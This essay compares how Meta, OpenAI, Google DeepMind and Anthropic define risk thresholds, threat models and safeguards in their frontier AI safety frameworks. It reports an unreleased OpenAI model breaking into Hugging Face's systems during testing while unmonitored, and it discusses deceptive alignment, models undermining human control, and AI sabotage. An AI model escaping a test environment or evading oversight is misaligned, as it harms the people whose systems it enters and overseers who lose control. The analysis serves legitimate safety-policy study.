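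Meta kept the same ratings for a variant called Muse Spark Contemplating, which coordinates several agents. But it rated Muse Spark 1.1, released in July 2026, as high risk in cybersecurity before safeguards because it could not rule that level out, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The model completed one of Irregular's ten attack scenarios, in one of 20 attempts, and gained an initial foothold in six, up from three. Meta had also opened an API, which lets outside developers build their own tools around the model. Muse Spark 1.3 followed in September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

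### Does the list find the real dangers?

Meta argues that an ability alone is a poor guide to danger, because people can use the same ability to help or to harm. It hopes that asking what a model would enable will help it avoid "over-ascribing risk" and focus on urgent threats instead of a wide range of theoretical ones. The cyber results support this. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9 per cent of the professional-level challenges in Cybench, a capture-the-flag benchmark, on the first attempt, but it completed a full attack in only one of 200 attempts. If Meta had set its threshold at the capture-the-flag ability named in 2025, it would have greatly overestimated the model's ability to carry out attacks.

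Meta also expects thresholds based on outcomes to last longer than thresholds based on capabilities. That expectation has held up well for biological and chemical weapons, but Meta rewrote all three of its cybersecurity outcomes within 14 months.

A list can only direct effort towards the harms on it. The 2025 list left out loss of control entirely, although METR's 2023 proposal had already raised it. It also had gaps within cybersecurity. Its scenarios covered well-protected company networks, popular software and scams, but not, for example, a model that could write attack code for the industrial controls of a poorly defended waterworks. The 2026 wording probably does cover this.

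Meta accepts that it can't anticipate everything. It runs regular threat-modelling exercises to find new outcomes and has promised to review its framework at least once a year. A framework organised by capability can also leave out a whole area. But if it sets a general threshold for writing attack code, any model that crosses it needs safeguards, even if nobody had considered an attack on waterworks. Meta's format doesn't protect against unlisted uses of a familiar ability in this way.

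A model might also help with many scenarios without being decisive in any of them. Under the 2025 test, partial help could earn a high rating at most. Version 2 is better in this respect because it also covers models that contribute to attacks directed by people. Its harder cyber tests include automating a single step, if that step currently holds attackers back. In the first Muse Spark report, Meta acknowledges that a model good at individual steps could help attackers who manage the rest themselves, but still gives the model's failure to combine those steps as a main reason for the moderate rating.

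Small contributions to the 2026 framework's 12 scenarios remain a problem, because they can add up even when none is substantial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each scenario has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of happening in a given year, and that a new model raises each chance to 0.8 per cent. The chance that at least one happens then rises from about 5.8 per cent (1 − 0.995¹²) to about 9.2 per cent (1 − 0.992¹²). A reviewer could reasonably decide that an extra 0.3 percentage points is not a substantial contribution to any one scenario, and rate the model moderate. Meta says it aggregates its assessments across scenarios but gives no rule for doing so, and a model reaches the high level only if it contributes substantially to at least one scenario.

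## Starting from capabilities: OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Unlike Meta, which starts from harms, OpenAI and Google DeepMind start from a few areas of ability, such as cybersecurity. They set one or more levels within each area and attach a short statement of harm to every level. In this capability-category format, safeguards depend on the level a model has reached, so the developer doesn't need to decide in advance which catastrophe the model might help to cause.

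For example, the beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) included a persuasion category, which OpenAI has since removed. The framework graded models from harmless to extreme by how persuasive their writing and conversation could be, because a model can produce such material at almost no cost.

| Level | How persuasive the model is | Harm OpenAI linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Negligible, because such articles are already common |
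| Medium | As persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece | Help for biased journalism, political campaigns and scams |
| High | As persuasive as "a country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Able to make almost anyone act against their own interests | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

Researchers can test at least the lower levels in the middle column, for example by giving one group of readers a model's article and another group a journalist's, then comparing how much each group's views change. They have no comparable way to test the right-hand column. The format doesn't require one, but it also leaves out most of the threat model. OpenAI did not describe who would try to swing an election with a High model, how they would reach voters, or what prevents them from doing it already.

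Google's thresholds give even less detail about the scenario. Its critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons refers to uplift "in reference scenarios". Google says it has developed specific scenarios for each domain, but it doesn't include them in the framework.

The format does make testing easier to organise. In 2023 OpenAI explained that it could fine-tune a model for one kind of misuse to test something close to the worst case, hire specialists for each category, and design safeguards that would not disrupt everything else the model does. A rise in any single category would trigger its commitments, even if the model had not improved in the others. OpenAI conceded that the categories overlap and interact, and that it had grouped some risks for operational efficiency.

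Both companies have covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research in every version of their frameworks, though OpenAI at first put AI research under a wider heading. They have added, dropped or reorganised nearly all their other headings.

### OpenAI's scorecard of 2023

OpenAI's beta framework had four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. Each category had four levels, from Low to Critical, and OpenAI gave a "rationale for threshold" for each level.

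OpenAI planned to record two scores per category, one for the model without safeguards and one for the model with them, on a public-facing summary called the Scorecard. It could release a model only if its scores with safeguards were all Medium or lower, and develop it further only if they were all High or lower. OpenAI promised to run the tests before, during and after training, including whenever "effective compute", which also accounts for better algorithms, had more than doubled.

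A model might score High in cybersecurity without safeguards but Medium after OpenAI trains it to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI could then release the model, but would still have to protect its weights at the level required for a High model.

The rationales were brief, but some described the obstacle an attacker faces. For example, OpenAI gave a Medium rating to a model that doubles the speed of professional hackers, because carrying out a cyberattack is a scarce skill that people generally learn from experience. It also gave a Medium rating to a model that helps experts make known CBRN weapons, reasoning that the added risk was limited because such experts already have the expertise and a reputation to protect. Readers who think trained experts are the most likely attackers can see where they disagree with OpenAI.

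OpenAI called its levels "speculative" and expected to refine them as research progressed.

### High and Critical in 2025

The second version of OpenAI's framework, published in April 2025, has only two capability levels, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model even during development.

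OpenAI also changed the categories. It narrowed CBRN to biological and chemical weapons, removed persuasion, and split model autonomy into three parts. It kept AI self-improvement as a Tracked Category and moved the other two, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, to its Research Categories. It argued that self-improvement is a distinct risk that needs different tests.

OpenAI gave four reasons for the new version:

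- Until then, its models had been too weak to pose severe risks even without safeguards, but it expected this to change soon, which meant planning safeguards across the company.
- It was releasing models more often and needed tests that it could run quickly, with occasional deeper studies to check them.
- More developers were building frontier models, so it wanted to share its latest thinking.
- It had learned from its own experience and from other companies' frameworks.

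OpenAI also replaced the Scorecard with two documents. According to its announcement, a Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report covers the design of the protections and the evidence that they work. The change removes an ambiguity in the 2023 scores, which could fall either because a model was less capable or because it refused to answer. Under the new system, a model with a High capability is still rated High no matter how strong its safeguards are.

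OpenAI's framework became less informative when it dropped the Low and Medium levels. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* acknowledges that these levels may have had no practical function, since OpenAI was willing to release Medium models anyway, but argues that they helped people think about how dangerous different models were. Under the 2025 version, a model just short of High and a model that can barely write code both fall below the threshold. Outsiders can try to estimate how close a model is to High from the test results OpenAI still publishes with its major releases, but OpenAI no longer explains why the abilities below High are tolerable.

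The central table in the 2025 framework lists each threshold with its associated risk of severe harm and the required safeguards. Some entries make the link to harm clear. At the Critical level for biological and chemical weapons, for example, OpenAI describes a novel agent that could kill millions of people. Other entries describe something well short of severe harm as OpenAI defines it. For High cybersecurity, OpenAI writes mainly that automation "may upset the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance", without explaining how this would lead to harm on that scale. The entry for High self-improvement describes a milestone by which OpenAI should have made progress on its safety research and security, which may be a sensible reason for a threshold but isn't a harm.

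A single heading can also cover harms that differ from each other. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category, because biological threats could be more severe. Relying on these tests could mislead, since a biological test alone would not have shown Muse Spark's lead over the best open-weight model on Meta's chemical tasks.

In all three Critical rows, OpenAI committed to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls, which it had not yet done.

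### The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Three months later it announced changes to the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the document, most of which dated back to 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text by early December 2026, so the April 2025 version is the latest available.

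Two events led to the announcement. While OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Separately, OpenAI found that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the break-in, had a Critical cybersecurity capability. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold under the existing framework. It was the company's first model to do so in any category.

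OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. OpenAI wants the next version to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, and to reflect what future models can do and the environments they operate in.

The break-in shows why the environment matters. Under the 2025 framework, most safeguards against misuse apply before release, and the strictest requirements during development begin at Critical. But a model that breaks out of a test can do damage before anyone decides whether to release it. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that chief scientist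 Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Such underestimates are a serious problem for any framework in which safeguards depend on a capability finding, because a developer that underestimates a model will also protect it too lightly.

OpenAI's new monitoring rule partly avoids this problem. It covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model. Because the threshold is Sol's capability rather than a level in a Tracked Category, OpenAI doesn't have to link a new model to a specific harm before monitoring it. The monitoring uses a lot of compute, about 20 per cent of the inference compute that it covers.

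OpenAI's later publications are consistent with this. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats that as a distant goal, but says it is working on a framework to codify the practice. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, organises safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

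OpenAI also wants some thresholds to apply to the whole industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it has called for agreed limits on how far AI systems can exceed human abilities, and would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each limit. One proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to compare across models but doesn't directly measure whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and OpenAI would use it alongside other tests. The proposal doesn't specify where the thresholds should be.

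Capability categories may matter less in the new framework if it follows these documents. A developer could require a safety argument for every large training run and use the categories mainly to decide what the argument must cover.

### Google's four versions

Google published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. Version 3.1, from April 2026, was still the newest in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Google has kept the critical capability level as its main threshold but has regrouped the domains in every revision.

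| Version | Domains |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI research |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Misuse: CBRN, cyber, AI research. Deceptive alignment: an initial approach |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Misuse: CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation. AI research. Misalignment: exploratory |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Misuse: CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation. AI research and misalignment, combined |

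The treatment of AI research has changed the most. In version 2.0, Google treated it as an ability that someone might misuse. By version 3.1, Google considered it a "cross-cutting risk factor", because a model that speeds up AI development could worsen misuse, misalignment and "structural" risks, which have no single culprit. The newer approach fits the danger better, since AI could advance too fast for society to manage even if nobody intends harm.

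Google's treatment of misalignment has changed too. Version 2.0 of its framework addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model conceals aims that conflict with its developer's. It set two levels of reasoning ability, one at which a model might begin to undermine human control and a higher one at which automated monitoring would no longer be adequate. Version 3.1 uses a single lower-tier level for stealth and situational awareness to mark where misalignment risks may begin. For severe harm, it relies on the two critical levels for AI research.

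Oddly, the merger means that a model that is very good at evading oversight but mediocre at AI research would reach no critical level for misalignment. Google may believe that the two abilities will develop together, or that the most severe misalignment risks depend on AI research, but it doesn't argue for either in the framework.

Google has given only short explanations for its revisions. For version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance and mitigation. It also described its risk assessments in more detail. In version 3.1, it raised the recommended security for models that reach the critical levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The new "Security Level 2+" starts from the second level of the research institute RAND's scheme and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced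 criminal or other non-state groups.

### How Google decides that a model has reached a level

Google assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, except for some low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It reassesses a later version only if that version's added abilities undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. The main tests are "early warning evaluations", in which Google gives the model extra tools and computing power to see what people could build with it.

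Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level. It is meant to warn Google that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. The response usually centres on safeguards, but if Google decides the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it can move the alert threshold instead.

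Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google sets the alert threshold at 60 per cent on a hacking test and a model scores 65. Experts find that the model solves textbook problems but fails against real networks, so Google raises the threshold to 80 per cent. This would be reasonable, because the test was easier than Google had thought. But outsiders can't tell whether such a change is justified or merely convenient unless Google publishes both thresholds and its reasons, which the framework doesn't require.

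Google's misuse thresholds also differ from OpenAI's in a less obvious way. OpenAI usually describes an ability in one column and the harm in the next, so testers can decide whether a model has reached the level by studying the model. Google includes the harm in the threshold. Its CBRN and cyber levels require uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and expected harm depends on how many people would use the ability and what would happen when they did:

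extra expected deaths per year = attempts per year × increase in the chance of success × deaths per success

If a model raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points, a successful attack kills 4,000 people, and ten groups try each year, the extra expected harm is 2,000 deaths a year (10 × 0.05 × 4,000). If only one group tries, it is 200. The same model might therefore reach the critical level in the first case but not the second. Google calls these levels capability levels, but in the Frontier Model Forum's terms they are partly risk thresholds.

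This wording keeps Google's threshold tied to harm even when models become too capable for a particular test, but testing alone can't show whether a model has crossed it. The wording also fits poorly with Google's description of a critical level as the minimal set of capabilities needed to cause severe harm, since neither the CBRN nor the cyber level lists specific capabilities.

Google's table has a "rationale" column, as OpenAI's beta did, but Google uses it to explain the recommended security. For cyberattacks, Google recommends Security Level 2+, arguing that automated defences and social adaptation make the benefit of stricter security too small to justify the harm to innovation. The column doesn't explain why Google put the capability level where it did.

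### Tracked capability levels

Version 3.1 of Google's framework introduced tracked capability levels for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. There are two so far, one for CBRN weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. Google says it may add others as its threat modelling develops.

A tracked level brings some of the obligations of a critical level, but not all of them:

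| Obligation | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk that remains after safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Write a safety case | No | Yes |
| Set an alert threshold in advance | No | Yes |
| Recommend a specific security level | No | Yes |
| Aim to inform governments of an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | No | Yes |

The lower tier fills a gap, because Google automatically considers a model's risk acceptable for development and deployment if the model reaches neither kind of level. Without the CBRN tracked level, this might apply to a model that could help someone kill a few dozen people with a chemical weapon. Google now has to assess such a model's safeguards before releasing it externally. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed its lower levels a year earlier. But OpenAI's Medium level had not prevented a release, whereas Google can hold back a model at its tracked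 level if the remaining risk is too high.

For stealth and situational awareness, the process at the new level also covers use inside the company. Google promises to periodically assess the misalignment risk from a model at this level, including when staff use it for sensitive work such as building security infrastructure. If Google finds the internal risk unacceptable, it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

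Google was applying both tiers by October 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the critical and tracked levels for CBRN weapons and has a section on threat models for each domain. The report discusses AI research and misalignment together under the heading "Loss of Control", a name the framework doesn't use for the domain.

### Vague levels and room for judgement

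Critics of both companies say the levels are imprecise. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April revision, notes that the tracked and critical levels for CBRN weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google does not explain. It also calls the stealth level "notably vague", because it isn't clear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it.

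The complaint about the CBRN levels is hard to answer. Whether Google has to write a safety case depends on which of the two words applies, so even an approximate number of casualties would help. The stealth level is vague partly for a better reason. A model reaches it when Google "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. This puts the burden of proof on Google, so if Google's tests are poor, it should conclude that the model has reached the level. The weakness is that Google decides what counts as ruling something out.

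The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related criticism of OpenAI's High cybersecurity threshold, which it says "sounds pretty vague". More specifically, it objects that the threshold is about automating attacks, while a model might greatly increase what human hackers can do long before it automates anything. For example, if a model writes the industrial control code for the gang attacking a waterworks and the gang does everything else, the model has not automated the whole operation. OpenAI could still count this case, since the threshold covers removing bottlenecks by automation or other means, but the wording does not require it to. The post also finds it very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need that its safeguards against misuse work, though it regards biological and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that a developer can withdraw.

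Both companies defend their flexibility by saying that the science is immature. Google describes its framework as based on "early and evolving research" and accepts that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. It may wait until a model reaches a capability level before choosing specific safeguards, because it can't always anticipate what models beyond the current frontier will need. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". OpenAI made a similar case in 2023 when it called its framework a living document.

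This is a good argument against fixing every test and safeguard years in advance, since OpenAI would probably have specified the wrong protections for Astra if it had tried in 2023. It is weaker against defining the harm. Google doesn't need better evaluations to decide whether "severe" means a hundred deaths or ten thousand, because that is a choice about what it is trying to prevent.

Google is also flexible about the baseline. To decide whether a model has reached a level, it measures misuse uplift against a world without generative AI, which prevents risk creep at that step. But when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider other companies' models. If a comparable public model has few safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. For the third model in the earlier example of risk creep, Google would count the full 12-point rise in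 the criminal group's chance of success, but it could still release the model with weaker safeguards because the second model was already on sale.

Google has the same discretion over security. It can accept less than the recommended level if its protection matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It recommends its highest level, Security Level 4, for a model that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it. That is reasonable because thieves could steal an equally capable model from a less careful company. But the framework doesn't commit Google to Level 4 if its competitors refuse.

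## From safety levels to safety arguments: Anthropic

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026 because it, too, is reluctant to bind itself when its competitors don't. The earlier policy matched dangerous capabilities with sets of safeguards that Anthropic promised to put in place. The new one matches each capability with an argument that a developer should be able to make, and specifies which people and AI systems the argument has to cover. The change makes it clearer whom Anthropic is worried about, but Anthropic's actions are now harder to predict.

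The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists what changed in each version. Anthropic does not appear to have published a newer version by early December 2026.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | AI Safety Levels for both models and safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Capability thresholds separate from the safeguards they require |
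| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from a security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite around arguments, Risk Reports and public goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Larger role for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in outside reviews |
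| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Research threshold revised again; new rules on redactions |

### AI Safety Levels

In 2023 Anthropic graded both its models and its safeguards by AI Safety Levels (ASLs). An ASL-3 model was one that required ASL-3 safeguards. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined because safeguards for models several generations away were difficult to specify.

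A single grade for a whole model gives little information about the threat. A model could require ASL-3 protections because it helped people make weapons or because it could copy itself and survive without human help. Filters on users' questions might deal with the first danger but would do little about the second.

Anthropic also set the threshold for self-copying before it had worked out the threat model. It later explained that it had wanted "some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". Once it understood the threats better, it concluded that the abilities it had specified did not justify ASL-3 protections.

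Version 2.0 therefore used "ASL" only for groups of safeguards and introduced separate capability thresholds. Self-copying became a "checkpoint" that prompted further tests, and Anthropic added a threshold for models' ability to do AI research, which it feared could advance AI faster than anyone could assess the dangers. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they might miss a new risk or raise the alarm too early. Its staff now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic had already run into the problem with fixed tests. According to its page of policy updates, it had replaced its original autonomy tasks with ones it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.

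In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. It had found that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

In its next revision, in May 2025, Anthropic changed a safeguard on the basis of its threat model. It excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the weapons threat depended on large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats a model's safeguards for any request, was more likely to cause that than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The threat behind the research threshold was sabotage by the AI itself, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal the model. The argument is reasonable, but the change also made an imminent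 requirement easier to meet, because Anthropic first activated ASL-3 protections that same month.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help persuade others to act. When a model crossed one, Anthropic would introduce the safeguards itself and use its evidence to press governments and other developers to do the same. But it was hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It applied the stricter safeguards as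 a precaution, but had only a weak case for asking others to do the same.

Its other reasons were about what would happen after a model crossed a threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation, and Anthropic doubted that one company could meet the requirements it had planned for later levels. For example, RAND describes its own Security Level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

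The rewrite did not make the thresholds less ambiguous. In version 3.4, Anthropic still says it can't give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations would show that a model has crossed one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the scores go up with each model and Anthropic then decides whether they have gone up enough. He agrees that this model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, but asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

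On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two research thresholds, which concerned the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that this conclusion was increasingly difficult to support and required more subjective judgement than it would like, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy dropped the lower threshold, so Anthropic no longer had to decide whether its models could replace a junior researcher. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic also stopped promising the "affirmative case" on safety that the lower threshold would have required. The new version kept a form of the higher threshold and still covered sabotage under a separate one.

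### The three-column table

Anthropic now sets out four thresholds in a table. The left column describes a level of capability or use. The middle column summarises what Anthropic plans to do at that level, regardless of what its competitors do. The right column gives its recommendations for the whole industry. Each recommendation calls for "a strong argument" that certain actors will not cause a catastrophe, then lists measures that the argument would probably need.

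| Threshold | Actors the argument must cover | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams, including opportunistic thieves of model weights | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Well-resourced and well-staffed groups, including those that steal or modify a model | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses; identify the most worrying pathways and advise policymakers |
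| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | The AI systems themselves | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, monitoring and overall risk |
| Automated research in key fields | All users, including those backed by leading states; malicious insiders; the AI systems themselves | Security research, logs of critical AI development, alignment tests, attacks on its own safeguards, and outside review |

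The threshold for misaligned AI depends on how people use a system as well as on what it can do. It applies to AI that people rely on heavily and that has access to sensitive assets, so Anthropic could cross it by giving an existing model more responsibility.

The right-hand column restates the threat model by listing who might cause the harm. This is most useful for automated research, where the left-hand column describes a dangerous acceleration but no attacker. The right-hand column lists users, employees and the AI systems, along with their means of access. Users might work through Anthropic's products or steal the weights, while employees might use internal tools with fewer restrictions.

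The recommended arguments differ in whether they cover an engineer with access to a model's weights who takes a bribe from a wealthy terrorist group. For known weapons, the argument is about small teams and opportunistic theft, so it might not cover the engineer. For novel weapons, it has to cover well-resourced groups that obtain stolen weights, which probably includes this one. For automated research, it explicitly covers malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive. Readers can infer from these differences how Anthropic thinks the danger grows, which they could not do from an AI Safety Level number.

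Politics also affects which attackers developers would need to defend against. For the two higher levels of security, Anthropic would have developers defend against the strongest plausible attackers that are not subject to a credible safety regime. If two rival companies both joined such a regime, neither would have to defend its weights against the other, but both would still have to consider a foreign intelligence service outside the regime.

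Anthropic has made some of the thresholds clearer since February. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons referred to a model that could "significantly help" threat actors. Since version 3.3, it has identified a shortage of expert specialists as the obstacle and the best AI models of 2023 as a baseline. But the right-hand column still refers to actors becoming "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, without giving a number.

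Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and all references to cyber operations from version 3.0 of the policy, without explanation. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking abilities, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports these tests separately from the RSP evaluations. The argument for automated research applies to catastrophic harm of any kind, so it would have to cover a catastrophic cyberattack, but a model could become very good at hacking before it reached that threshold.

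The table doesn't describe the steps that would lead to each harm. Anthropic leaves those to its Risk Reports, which have to specify its threat models and explain how it chose them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims, so critics have something specific to dispute. One of the claims is that the threat modelling is sufficient. However, readers now have to piece a threat together from several documents that don't always use the same names. For example, the system card calls the weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, but the policy doesn't use those labels.

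### Who judges the argument

An argument is harder to check than a list of controls. If a policy requires two people to approve any access to the weights, an auditor can find out whether that happens. If it requires a strong argument that no insider can misuse the model, the auditor has to judge whether the argument considers every likely method and whether the evidence is good enough. Anthropic prefers arguments because it found lists "overly rigid" for future models. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide.

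For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. This is awkward because the argument for automated research has to cover the chief executive, among others. As a check, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, receive each Risk Report, and at least 200 employees see it without redactions. The board and the trust must also approve any report in which Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

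### The gap between plan and recommendation

Comparing the two columns shows where Anthropic's plans may fall short of what it thinks safety requires. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommendations for known weapons and misaligned AI, though it offers no guarantee. It doesn't say this about novel weapons. For those, it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's Level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. But it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, a standard whose scope excluded sophisticated insiders. If the bribed engineer stole a model that could help design a novel weapon, Anthropic could have kept its promise without meeting its recommendation.

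Much of the plan for automated research comes from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals that Anthropic hopes will be a "forcing function" for work across the company. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as effective as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. But the goal applied only to safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, while the recommended argument covers catastrophic harm of any kind.

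The recommendations become binding on Anthropic only in certain circumstances, which involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument for safety and delay its work until it has one or loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument, it will at least match their protections, again delaying if necessary.

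Neither commitment would apply if Anthropic had three competitors with highly capable models, two well protected and one badly protected. This situation seems at least as likely as the two that Anthropic chose, and it leaves the company to decide for itself what to do. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost, but it wouldn't necessarily delay a model to do so.

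It may also be unclear whether a model counts as highly capable. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a system card that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the research threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company. But the commitments about competitors depend on a model crossing the threshold, so the announcement to investors doesn't settle whether those commitments apply.

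### Objections to the loss of commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that version 3 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A critic who replied to him in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thinks this understates the problem, because Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was binding.

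Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They think Anthropic had three options: to keep the commitment and pause, to keep it and use the escape clause, or to drop it openly and explain why. They prefer the third because the second would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But they point out that Anthropic has reversed its original position, and will now adopt stronger safeguards only if its competitors do or it has a clear lead.

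They also think a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took a danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act. They doubt that people would react as strongly if Anthropic instead called the risk unacceptable in a published Risk Report and released the model anyway.

On the other hand, Anthropic may be more candid about its thresholds if crossing them has milder consequences. Its November announcement fits this view, because Anthropic declared the research threshold met before any single model had clearly reached it. But the company was also under outside pressure. Mowshowitz reports that a few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold.

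On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Version 3.1 had already made explicit that Anthropic could pause when the policy didn't require it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the pause, describes Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 would have required this pause by itself, so outsiders can't tell from the policy alone which threat would justify another one.

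## Scores, benchmarks and borrowed lists: how other developers state threats

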